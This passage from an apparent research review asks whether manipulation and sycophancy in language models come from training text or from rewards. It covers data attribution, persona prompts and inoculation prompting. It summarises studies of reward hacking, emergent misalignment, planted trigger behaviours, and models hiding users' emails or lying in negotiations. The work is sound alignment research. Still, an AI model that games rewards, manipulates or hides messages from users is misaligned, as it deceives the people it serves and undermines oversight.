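$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

As Christian and colleagues note, under mild conditions one can put any two models into this formula and calculate a reward that would turn one into the other. They did this for Gemma and Llama, using a version of the score that discounts improbable words. In all 21 pairings of different sizes, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". No developer trained Gemma on such a reward. Any difference in behavior can be written as a reward, so comparing the behavior of two finished models isn't enough to determine whether text or reward made them different.

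### Describing the intervention

Reports of these experiments are more useful if they replace the terms "data" and "reward" with the specific texts, preference labels and loss that the researchers changed. The following results are easier to interpret when described this way.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Preference labels, reversed | Responses, DPO loss, starting model | Sycophancy fell from 35% to 0.6% |
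| Blank and colleagues | SFT loss, without the rejected responses | Prompts, preferred responses, starting model | Less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy |
| *Alignment Tampering* | Responses, so that biased ones were no better than others | Judge, method of labeling, reward model's loss | Best-of-N no longer increased the bias |
| Christian and colleagues | Model from which the reward model started | Preference pairs, loss, training settings | Reward models ranked values differently |
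| Tang and colleagues | Order of the saved responses | Responses, labels, loss, starting model | Little better than a fixed dataset on three of four tasks |

The last two rows show that a full description needs the starting point of every model, including the reward model, as well as the texts, labels and loss. It also needs to specify whether each response came from the version of the model that was being trained on it.

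The content hypothesis predicts that manipulation will fall if researchers remove depictions of it from the training text while keeping the same judge to label responses and the same loss. The objective hypothesis predicts that manipulation will change if researchers change the labels on a fixed set of responses. Both predictions can be true, and researchers can test them without deciding whether a DPO dataset counts as data or as a reward. In a crossed design, using one fixed reward model isolates the corpus's effect on the model being trained. If researchers instead train a new reward model for each corpus, the results also include the corpus's effect on the reward.

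## Can manipulation be traced to particular training examples?

The experiments so far changed a whole corpus or a whole reward. Training-data attribution instead estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior. Its methods all approximate how the behavior would change if a developer removed that example and retrained the model. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every example, and preference datasets often contain hundreds of thousands. Researchers therefore calculate scores from a single trained model. In the more convincing studies, they then remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and check whether the behavior declines.

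### From retraining to a formula

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s. They give the influence of a training example $z$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta).$$

- $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained model's parameters.
- $\phi$ is a number that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of a manipulative reply to a test prompt. Its gradient $\nabla_\theta\phi$ is the change in parameters that raises it fastest.
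- $\mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)$ is the model's loss, or error score, on the example. Training on $z$ moves the parameters against this gradient.
- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resists each change in the parameters, and its inverse gives more weight to changes that meet little resistance.

The result is the rate at which the behavior changes as $z$ gets more weight in training. With $n$ examples, removing $z$ changes $\phi$ by about $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$.

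Suppose a model has one parameter, which training sets to the average of the examples' values. An example's influence on that parameter is its value minus the average. If the values are 1, 2 and 9, the average is 4 and the influence of the 9 is 5. The formula divides this influence by the number of examples, so it predicts that removing the 9 lowers the average by about 1.7. The average actually falls by 2.5. With thousands of examples, the error for a single removal would be negligible, but it becomes significant again when researchers remove many examples at once. In this toy model, the estimate for removing a fifth of the data is 20% too small.

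Language models add further problems. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, which real training rarely does. The full Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. The formula also adds up individual effects, so it misses interactions. If two examples teach the same thing, removing either one alone may change nothing, although removing both would.

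**Gradient similarity** is an estimate that takes less compute because it leaves out the Hessian. It measures whether training on the example moves the parameters in a direction that also increases the behavior. Many versions divide by the lengths of the two gradients so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate.

**Projection** uses the model's internal activity instead. While processing text, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations for responses that show a trait, subtract the average for responses that don't, and treat the difference as a direction $v$ for the trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, showed how projection relates to the formula above. They took activity along $v$ as the behavior $\phi$, then dropped both the Hessian and the way the parameters link the training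 example to the test prompt. This leaves roughly

$$v^\top \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big],$$

where $a$ is the activation, $y$ is the training response to prompt $x$, and $y'$ is what the model would have written by itself. A still simpler version keeps only $v^\top a(x,y)$. It can give a high score to a response that teaches nothing, because the model already writes that way. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 142 with the difference and 57 with the simplest version.

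These shortcuts rank training examples differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Rankings based on gradients agreed only weakly with rankings based on internal activity or on similarity between texts. A list of influential examples is therefore tentative until someone tests it by retraining the model without them.

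### Removing examples and retraining

Two studies ran this check on emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior spreads beyond the narrow area of training. Neither measured manipulation itself, though Kowal and colleagues included sycophancy.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on four datasets in which half the examples contained errors or harmful material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and the rest were sound. A language model then rated the fine-tuned models for "evil" and for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Removing the training examples that attribution methods scored highest generally lowered these ratings. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 with the full dataset and about ten times higher with the selected subset. The best attribution method was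 influence calculated for a trait direction. Simple projection sometimes failed completely when the training data, such as faulty solutions to math problems, had little in common with the test conversations.

Another experiment used a real dataset of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning a Qwen base model on all of the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that simple projection ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" rating of 0.8. The method that needs the least compute did best here, although the ratings differed by less than two points on a 100-point scale.

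An attribution method could do well on the synthetic datasets just by telling good examples from bad ones, because half of each dataset was sound. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, where every example was bad. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice, then compared different ways of choosing a fifth of them to remove. For each, they retrained the model 12 times, varying the random starting values and the order of the data.

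| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Chosen at random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Rated most harmful by a safety classifier | about 45% |
| Rated least harmful by the classifier | about 47% |

The influence scores clearly contain information that the harmfulness ratings lack. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant made almost no difference. But even the most effective removal eliminated only about a ninth of the misalignment, and training on a random 5% of the examples was enough to reach roughly the full rate. Many small subsets were therefore sufficient to cause the misalignment, and none of the fifths of the data that the researchers removed was necessary.

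An example's influence also depended on the model. Two training runs of the same model ranked the examples similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for a set of automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from another model could still guide filtering, but less effectively. A developer therefore can't compile a list of dangerous passages once and use it for every model.

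Paulo and colleagues could not fully explain what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by these qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence did. They also note that their scores do not measure interactions between examples.

### Scoring datasets for sycophancy

Yang and colleagues used projection to investigate which training stage contains the most sycophantic text. For each of three models, they computed a sycophancy direction by comparing the model's activations on answers that agree and disagree with the user, across 450 questions in which users state an opinion. They also used these directions to score the Reddit replies. To check the directions, they added each one to its model's activations while the model answered 20 other prompts. A judge's sycophancy rating rose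 by 26.5 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3. It rose by only 0.8 in OLMo 3, but subtracting the direction lowered it by 11.0.

They then calculated the average projection of samples from each stage's data. A score of zero is the average of all the sampled data for that model, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Pretraining | SFT | Preference tuning | SFT examples seen per preference example |
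|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | −0.069 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 | −0.077 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | −0.034 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 7 |

Yang and colleagues describe SFT and preference data as similarly sycophantic per example in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but not in OLMo 3. (Tülu 3's SFT data scores somewhat higher than its preference data in this table, but the two are comparable when scored through the base model.) In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT datasets. Since SFT also involves many more examples, they conclude that it probably exposes models to the most sycophancy.

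A high score does not show that an example teaches sycophancy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The highest-scoring datasets contained many texts about personas, with named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased". The direction may partly reflect this tone, which could accompany sycophancy without causing it. The scores also use the simplest projection, which does not account for what the model would have written anyway. The problem is greater for DPO, which trains the model on the contrast within each pair of responses. Preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones, but SFT data has no direct equivalent of this average difference within pairs.

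The argument from volume is even weaker. Scores are measured relative to the sample average, so multiplying them by volume doesn't measure total exposure. Pretraining text has a negative score and is far larger than the other corpora, so this calculation would imply that pretraining makes models much less sycophantic. But the base models already sided with users in over 70% of their answers on one of the same study's tests.

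Projection also needs text to score. For reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, developers had released only prompts and rewards, so Yang and colleagues could not score that stage, which was where OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most. Retraining one of these models without its highest-scoring SFT datasets would be a much better test of those datasets' role, and the open training recipes make this possible.

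### When filtering works and when it doesn't

Preference tuning of two OLMo models provides a useful contrast, because researchers applied nearly the same attribution method to both. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, this model sometimes complied with harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, while its SFT checkpoint almost never did. Nobody had planted the behavior. They took the following steps to trace it:

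1. For prompts where the behavior appeared, they subtracted the activations for the SFT checkpoint's response from those for the DPO checkpoint's response. The average difference gave a direction for the change.
2. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched.
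4. They changed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

Removing these pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Keeping them but switching their labels reduced harmful responses by 78%. Labeling errors seem to have been partly responsible, since some pairs marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal. The ranking cost about $30 to compute, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge, and worked better than either.

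Blank and colleagues tried the same approach on sycophancy, which rose sharply in OLMo 3 7B during DPO in their test. Removing up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs had only weak effects. They also tried the reverse, selecting 25,000 pairs they expected to be especially good at teaching sycophancy. They scored each pair by how much an instruction to be sycophantic made a model favor the preferred response over the rejected one. Training on the highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points compared with random pairs, and not at all under OLMo 3's own training settings. The same selection method worked on an older preference dataset.

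A search for openly sycophantic examples also found almost none. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. None of those 11 showed a model abandoning a right answer. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a false premise, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true.

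Neither hypothesis, in its simple form, easily explains this result. Sycophancy rose even though the text contained no behavior of this kind to imitate and the labels favored accuracy over agreement on visible cases. Six related training objectives that all contrast better and worse responses raised it at least as much as DPO did. The trait seems to come from many slight differences between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses, as the experiments with different pairs of source models suggested.

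Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the whole dataset. As evidence, they report that training on about 75,000 randomly sampled pairs, written by a large and a small Qwen model, was enough to match the official checkpoint's sycophancy. This result is consistent with a diffuse cause, but also with a small share of the pairs carrying the signal. If that share were 5%, a random 75,000 would include about 3,750 such pairs. The case for a diffuse cause therefore depends mainly on the failure of the two selection methods. A better method might still find a responsible subset, though this is less likely because both methods succeeded elsewhere.

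Attribution to single examples is unhelpful when the cause is spread across the dataset. If well under a third of the data is enough to produce the full effect, removing any one pair changes almost nothing, so each pair has an influence near zero even though together they cause the behavior. Attribution to single examples can reveal a cause that is concentrated in a small part of the data, as in OLMo 2. For a diffuse cause, it makes more sense to compare whole datasets that differ in which models wrote the responses or how the developers chose the labels.

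Manipulation could have a concentrated cause, such as a few thousand sales scripts in the SFT data, which filtering might catch. It could also have a diffuse cause, such as a slight tendency for better-rated answers to be warmer and more confident.

### A planted behavior with a known cause

The studies above used fixed datasets. Reinforcement learning is harder to analyze because the model generates its own training examples, called rollouts, during training. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution methods can identify the rollouts responsible for a behavior when the answer is known in advance. The test, BehaviorTrace, plants a behavior in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which learns to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT".

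The model first went through a short round of SFT on 10 examples of the behavior, because reinforcement learning needed some occurrences to reinforce. It then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. During the first 200 steps, about half of the responses were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT", and the responses that received it are the known cause of the behavior.

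Nautiyal tested this cause by removing training responses in an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, in which the bonus applied throughout training. Three runs used the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in training. Removing the rewarded responses lowered the rate of the behavior on 20 test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other responses, chosen at random, did not change the rate in any run. The smallest drop amounts to only three answers, but removing the rewarded responses had a larger effect than random removal in all three runs.

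In the first run, the behavior still appeared on about 65% of test prompts after the removal, which Nautiyal attributes to the SFT examples. So a handful of demonstrations accounted for most of the behavior, and the reward raised it to 100%. Looking only at the rewarded responses would have missed the SFT examples' larger contribution.

The attribution methods seemed to work at first. The table shows the share of top-ranked responses that belonged to the known cause for the best method in each run. It also shows this share for a control that ranked responses only by the size of their training gradient and contains no information about the planted behavior.

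| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The control reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best attribution method in two of the three runs. It did well because GRPO's gradient is zero, and the model learns nothing, when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so a large gradient mostly indicated that the bonus was active. Among the steps where the model did learn, every method, including random ranking, was close to chance. The test design caused part of this failure, because all the responses in one step shared a single gradient.

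Nautiyal therefore ran a second test that calculated a separate gradient for each response, using new responses from a saved checkpoint because the training logs had not kept the original text. The test measured how often a method ranked a response with the behavior above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. By this point, most responses showed the behavior, so those without it were improbable under the model, and ranking responses by probability alone did at least as well as the gradient methods. After adjustment for probability, matching the behavior's direction scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, and gradient size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. In the second run, a fresh set of responses from the same checkpoint lowered the direction score from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. A researcher who had done only one run could therefore have reported either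 success or failure.

In all three runs, the gradient of the planted word itself, rather than of the whole response, pointed in the same direction as a target built from real occurrences of the word. Attribution to particular words or passages may therefore work better than attribution to whole responses.

These findings come from a single-author study of one small model and one algorithm, and they need replication. A text search would find every instance of the planted behavior, but manipulation has no telltale word and may extend over several turns, which makes the poor results more worrying. However, the study tested only a few estimators, and Nautiyal leaves open whether better ones would do well on behavior that spreads across a response.

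### What attribution can show about reward

An attribution score depends on the training objective as well as the text. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient-similarity estimate of how much the behavior increases when training makes response $y$ more probable. If the behavior is flattery, a flattering response will usually have a positive $g$. The estimated contribution of an example is as follows.

| Training | Estimated contribution |
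|---|---|
| SFT on a response $y$ | $g(y)$ |
| First DPO update on a pair | proportional to $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ |
| Reinforcement learning on a response $y$ | $A(y)\, g(y)$ |

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are again the preferred and rejected responses, and the advantage $A(y)$ is the response's reward minus the typical reward for the prompt. Switching the labels of a DPO pair reverses the sign of its contribution without changing either text. In reinforcement learning, the same flattering response promotes flattery if its reward was above average and discourages it if below. A high score can come from a very flattering response with a modest reward or a slightly flattering one with a large reward, so studies should report $g$ and $A$ separately.

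Putting another reward's advantages into the last row would predict the effect of a small change in the scores of responses that the model has already written. It would leave out the feedback loop in which training changes the model's responses and the model then trains on those new responses. Attribution ranks examples under one objective and one training history, so researchers still have to train a model with each objective to compare them.

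Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran into a related limit in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, an early attempt to explain RLHF through attribution. They found that preference training on a popular dataset made small models less truthful and more likely to agree with stereotypes, and that SFT caused most of both changes. They adapted influence functions to SFT and DPO without much difficulty. For reinforcement learning with PPO, they could not attribute the language model's behavior directly, so they estimated which preference pairs had most influenced the reward model. These estimates can help explain why the reward model favors certain responses, but they don't show which preference pairs changed the language model's behavior. Li and colleagues also checked their scores against general trends and human intuition rather than by retraining.

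Tracing a behavior to particular examples does not by itself settle which of the two hypotheses is right. A flattering answer that won its comparison both depicts the behavior, as the content hypothesis predicts, and pleased the raters, as the objective hypothesis predicts. The experiment on OLMo 2 suggests using attribution to find the suspect pairs and then retraining with either the texts or the labels changed. Switching the labels worked better than deleting the pairs in that experiment, but it also trained the model to prefer refusals, so some of the extra improvement may come from that new preference rather than from removing the original cause. Giving the suspect pairs random labels would keep the texts in training without rewarding either response on average.

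## What can persona prompts reveal about the cause?

Persona prompting requires only a finished model, whereas tracing a behavior to training examples requires the training data, which most developers keep secret. A researcher asks the model to speak as a con artist, a salesperson or an honest adviser, puts each character in the same conversations, and measures how often each one manipulates the other person.

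If the model manipulates more when playing a con artist than when playing an adviser, it is able to manipulate and the context affects whether it does. The result doesn't show where the model learned to manipulate. It may have learned how con artists talk from crime novels in its pretraining text or sales scripts in its SFT data, or reward training may have made manipulative replies more likely in every role.

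Suppose Model A was trained on the corpus with much manipulative text and manipulates in 20% of its responses, without having been rewarded for it. Model B was trained on the cleaner corpus and at first manipulated in 2% of its responses, but a reward then multiplied its odds of manipulation by 12.25, which also gives 20%. Suppose also that in both models the con artist prompt multiplies the odds by 16, the salesperson prompt multiplies them by 3, and the honest adviser prompt divides them by 10.

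| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model B before the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Con artist | 80% | 80% | 24.6% |
| Salesperson | 42.9% | 42.9% | 5.8% |
| Honest adviser | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The two finished models respond identically to every prompt, but a developer would have to change the corpus to fix A and could fix B by changing the reward. Only the results in the last column distinguish them, and getting those results requires an earlier checkpoint.

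The bad-advice experiments by Paulo and colleagues are a partial parallel. Every model they tested became misaligned, but the most influential examples differed between models, so similar behavior doesn't imply that two models learned it from the same text.

A low rate of manipulation under the con artist prompt is also ambiguous, because the model may not have played the role. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions in 35 roles, some deceptive and some honest. A judge found that only 3,599 of the 5,250 replies clearly fitted the assigned role.

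### Is manipulativeness a single trait?

Persona prompts are often used to describe a model as more or less manipulative in general. A study from June 2026 gives reason to doubt that such a general trait exists. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments. They varied the instructions rather than the character:

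- **Framing** had five levels, from requiring honesty to permitting manipulation.
- **Incentive** had three levels, from no stated reward to a large one.
- **Difficulty** had three levels and determined how much the situation worked against the model. In the sales task, for example, the product could be good, mixed or defective.

The table gives the average size of each factor's effect. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because each environment has its own measure.

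| Environment | What counted as manipulation | Framing | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating a private valuation by more than 10% | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| Debate | Moving jurors toward a false position | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Village fund | Keeping tokens instead of sharing them | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Sales | Giving a buyer misleading or false answers | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
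| Committee | Overrating a favored candidate | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |
| Email inbox | Hiding messages on a topic from the user | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.017 |

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the instructions permitted it, then compared the rankings across the first five environments. The average rank correlation over the ten pairs of environments was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Four correlations were negative, and the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

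With six models, a single rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the individual values mean little. A strong general trait should still have made most of the correlations clearly positive. The measures also differ in kind, which would lower the correlations even if such a trait existed. For instance, the debate score partly reflects skill at argument, while the sales score counts false and misleading statements. It is also not certain which models were tested, since the paper's text names GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but its list of settings gives GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

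If manipulativeness isn't one trait, "preference tuning made the model manipulative" is too vague to test. The reward might have increased false sales claims, while pretraining text accounts for overstated valuations. A researcher has to name the behavior and the situation before looking for a cause. The low correlation is weaker evidence against a single cause than against a single trait. A reward for success could teach every model to mislead people whenever that helps them succeed, and the models would still rank differently across situations because some bargain better and others argue better.

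Difficulty had the largest effect in the three environments where a model could misrepresent facts, while framing or incentives had the largest effect where it could misrepresent its intentions or take manipulative actions. Zaman and colleagues correctly predicted this pattern for the email inbox before running that environment. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for having only six environments (p = 0.106).

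In this study's bargaining task, a penalty for lying reduced the model's payoff. At the highest penalty, five of the models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B, the only one that didn't reason before answering, barely changed. This measures how a model responds to payoffs described in its prompt, and doesn't test the objective hypothesis. The model's parameters didn't change, so the experiment can't show what a reward in training would have taught it.

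### The same personas at different checkpoints

Researchers can learn more from persona prompts by running them on the base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of the same model. They can then distinguish a change in which persona the model adopts by default from a change in how each persona behaves.

In the earlier example, a model writes manipulative advice 1% of the time as an honest adviser and 40% of the time as a swindler. Without a persona prompt, it speaks as the swindler 5% of the time, so about 3% of its advice is manipulative. Preference tuning then raises this rate to about 21%. The tuning may have made the model speak as the swindler as often as the adviser, or it may have multiplied the odds of manipulation by 9 on every prompt.

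| Prompt | Before | Only the default speaker changes | Every speaker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3% | 20.5% | 21.5% |
| Honest adviser | 1% | 1% | 8.3% |
| Swindler | 40% | 40% | 85.7% |

The rates without a persona are nearly the same, but the honest adviser's rate distinguishes the two explanations. The hypotheses predict the following patterns across all three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | If content is the main cause | If the objective is the main cause |
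|---|---|---|
| Base | The con artist manipulates often, and so does an unnamed speaker in situations like those in the text | The con artist may manipulate, but other speakers rarely do |
| SFT | The default rate follows the characters in the example responses, and named personas change little | The default speaker and the honest adviser still rarely manipulate |
| Preference-tuned | Much the same as after SFT | Manipulation rises even for the honest adviser, especially where it wins approval |

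If the honest adviser persona stays stable, that would suggest that earlier training supplied the behavior. It wouldn't prove that the reward had no effect, because a reward can also change which persona the model adopts by default. In the example, multiplying the odds of manipulation by 9 raises the swindler's probability from 5% to 17% on prompts without a persona, because the swindler writes more of the rewarded responses. Since the training text also changes between checkpoints, the cleanest test would give the same persona prompts to copies of one model trained with different rewards.

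The comparison also depends on each checkpoint following persona prompts equally well. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one model on mathematics in different ways and scored how well they stayed in character. The score fell from 3.19 to 2.53 after SFT, but only to 3.06 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. When the reinforcement learning prompts included varied personas, the score rose to 3.41. A con artist prompt could therefore produce less manipulation at a later checkpoint only because the model had become worse at staying in character.

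Training can also strengthen a model's response to persona prompts. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) attributes a model's ability to follow these prompts to instruction tuning, and *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) found a later version of GPT-4o much more sensitive than an earlier one to a prompt to be agreeable. Testing a harmless persona, such as a pirate, alongside the con artist would help detect such changes. If the model also plays the pirate less convincingly at a later checkpoint, a drop in its manipulation as the con artist probably reflects weaker role-play.

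The house-selling test by Abdulhai and colleagues is a partial version of this design because base and instruct models played the same role. Adding an honest agent and the SFT checkpoint would make the test much more informative about the cause.

### Persona directions in early pretraining

Researchers can also look for personas in a model's internal activity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) did this at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B for four personas: evil (which included manipulating people), sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

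Base models don't reliably follow instructions to adopt a character, so the researchers described one in the third person. For example, they might write that Alex intends to cause harm and ask what Alex would do with a neighbor's lost wallet. They used the model's continuations to calculate a direction for each persona, like the directions used to score training data for sycophancy. Steering, which means adding a persona's direction to the activations while the model writes, should make that persona more pronounced.

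Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, when the model could not yet write coherently enough for the method to work. Directions from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, which had been through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The earliest directions were rough, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the direction at the end of pretraining (1 would mean the same direction).

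The results were partly similar in Apertus 8B, where the first available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But directions for "evil" taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that persona representations originate in pretraining, and the timing supports them, since no rater's approval was involved at that stage. This is good evidence against the idea that preference tuning has to build a manipulative character from nothing. It is weaker evidence for the content hypothesis, which concerns why a model manipulates when nobody steers it. Any model that predicts stories well needs some representation of villains, even if it never behaves like one, and a later reward could make the model use that representation more.

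The effect of steering toward evil and sycophancy decreased mainly at the DPO stage. This may be consistent with the finding by Blank and colleagues that DPO made the same model abandon correct answers more often, because they measured its behavior without steering. The steering score measures how far an artificial push moves the model from its unsteered behavior, so the score can shrink because the unsteered model has become more sycophantic.

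A persona direction may capture a character's vocabulary rather than the character's dishonesty. Al Zami and colleagues tested directions built from deceptive and honest roles as lie detectors. Some of the lies were false claims not to know an answer. When these lies used exactly the same sentence as honest claims not to know, the three main persona directions did no better than random ones in Llama and Qwen, and only one of them clearly did better in Mistral. A direction extracted from con artists could respond to sales talk, whether or not anyone is being misled.

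### Prompts used during training

Prompts can also change what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to the training examples, then tested the model without that instruction. In one experiment, every training response was in Spanish and capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. The responses and the training objective were the same as in ordinary fine-tuning.

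Training a model on examples of insecure computer code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples greatly reduced this wider misbehavior, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A longer prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also reduced it, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the errors did not, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

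Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the response less surprising. If a model would write a Spanish reply with probability 0.1%, the SFT loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is 6.9. If the instruction raises that probability to 90%, the loss is 0.1, which leaves little pressure to change the model's general habits. In support of this, a prompt that relied on an invented association worked only after the researchers taught the model that association.

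Anthropic used the idea in reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating, for example by fooling a program's tests instead of writing a program that works. Models that learned to do this also became misaligned more broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling the model during training that such hacks were acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90%.

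Anthropic's explanation is that pretraining taught the model to associate cheating with bad character in general, and that permission to cheat breaks this link. If so, the wider misconduct depends on the reward that reinforces cheating, the pretraining text that created the association, and the instruction that determines whether the association applies. An experiment that varies only the corpus and the reward would miss the instruction's effect, and its results for the corpus and the reward could change with the training prompt used.

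Anthropic's experiment may have changed the training responses as well as the framing, because the instruction granting permission was also present when the model wrote them. Anthropic ran another version that added the instruction to existing responses and trained on them with SFT. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment then persisted, especially in tasks where the model acted as an agent. Because that version also replaced reinforcement learning with SFT, it doesn't show how much of the original reduction came from the framing. Tan and colleagues' experiments isolate the framing better because they kept the responses fixed, but they involved no reward.

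Inoculation may also hide a behavior instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model misbehaved again when given harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In another test, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the researchers restored the training instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own responses, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Anthropic's models trained on their own responses, which may partly explain their better result.

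This dependence on context can sometimes help identify a cause. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, as in a programming task, 22.3% were misaligned, while GPT-4o without this training gave no misaligned answers to the same prompt. A model could have learned the manipulation evoked by a con artist prompt almost anywhere in its training data, but little apart from the insecure code would link a Python template with bad advice. Similarly, if a model flattered people mainly when prompts had the format of one preference dataset, that dataset would be a likely cause. Researchers would then have to retrain the model with the dataset's preference labels changed to learn whether the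 responses or the preferences were responsible.

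## Which experiment could settle the question?

Each design covered so far leaves some way to mistake an effect of text for an effect of reward, or vice versa. The table ranks the designs by how well they separate the two effects, starting with the crossed design.

| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | What remains confounded | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross corpus and reward | Pretraining text and reward | SFT text, prompts, scoring | Side effects of swapping text; biases of the shared reward model | How much each cause adds, and whether its effect depends on the other |
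| 2. Change the reward | Reward | Starting model, prompts | The responses each copy writes and learns from | This reward changes manipulation in this model |
| 3. Change the corpus | Pretraining text | All later training | Amount, quality and subject of the text | This text changes manipulation under this later training |
| 4. Trace examples and retrain | A selected set of examples | Other data, objective | Text and label, if both go at once; causes spread over the whole dataset | These examples contribute under this objective |
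| 5. Compare checkpoints | Everything the developer changed in a stage | The model's earlier training | Text, objective, prompt format, amount of training | The behavior is present by the end of this stage |
| 6. Prompt for personas | The prompt | The finished model | All of its training | The model can manipulate, and context affects whether it does |

Changing the reward is a better experiment than changing the corpus because researchers can train exact copies of the same starting model with different rewards. If they remove text from the corpus, they have to replace it with other text, which may have its own effects.

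### Crossed experiments so far

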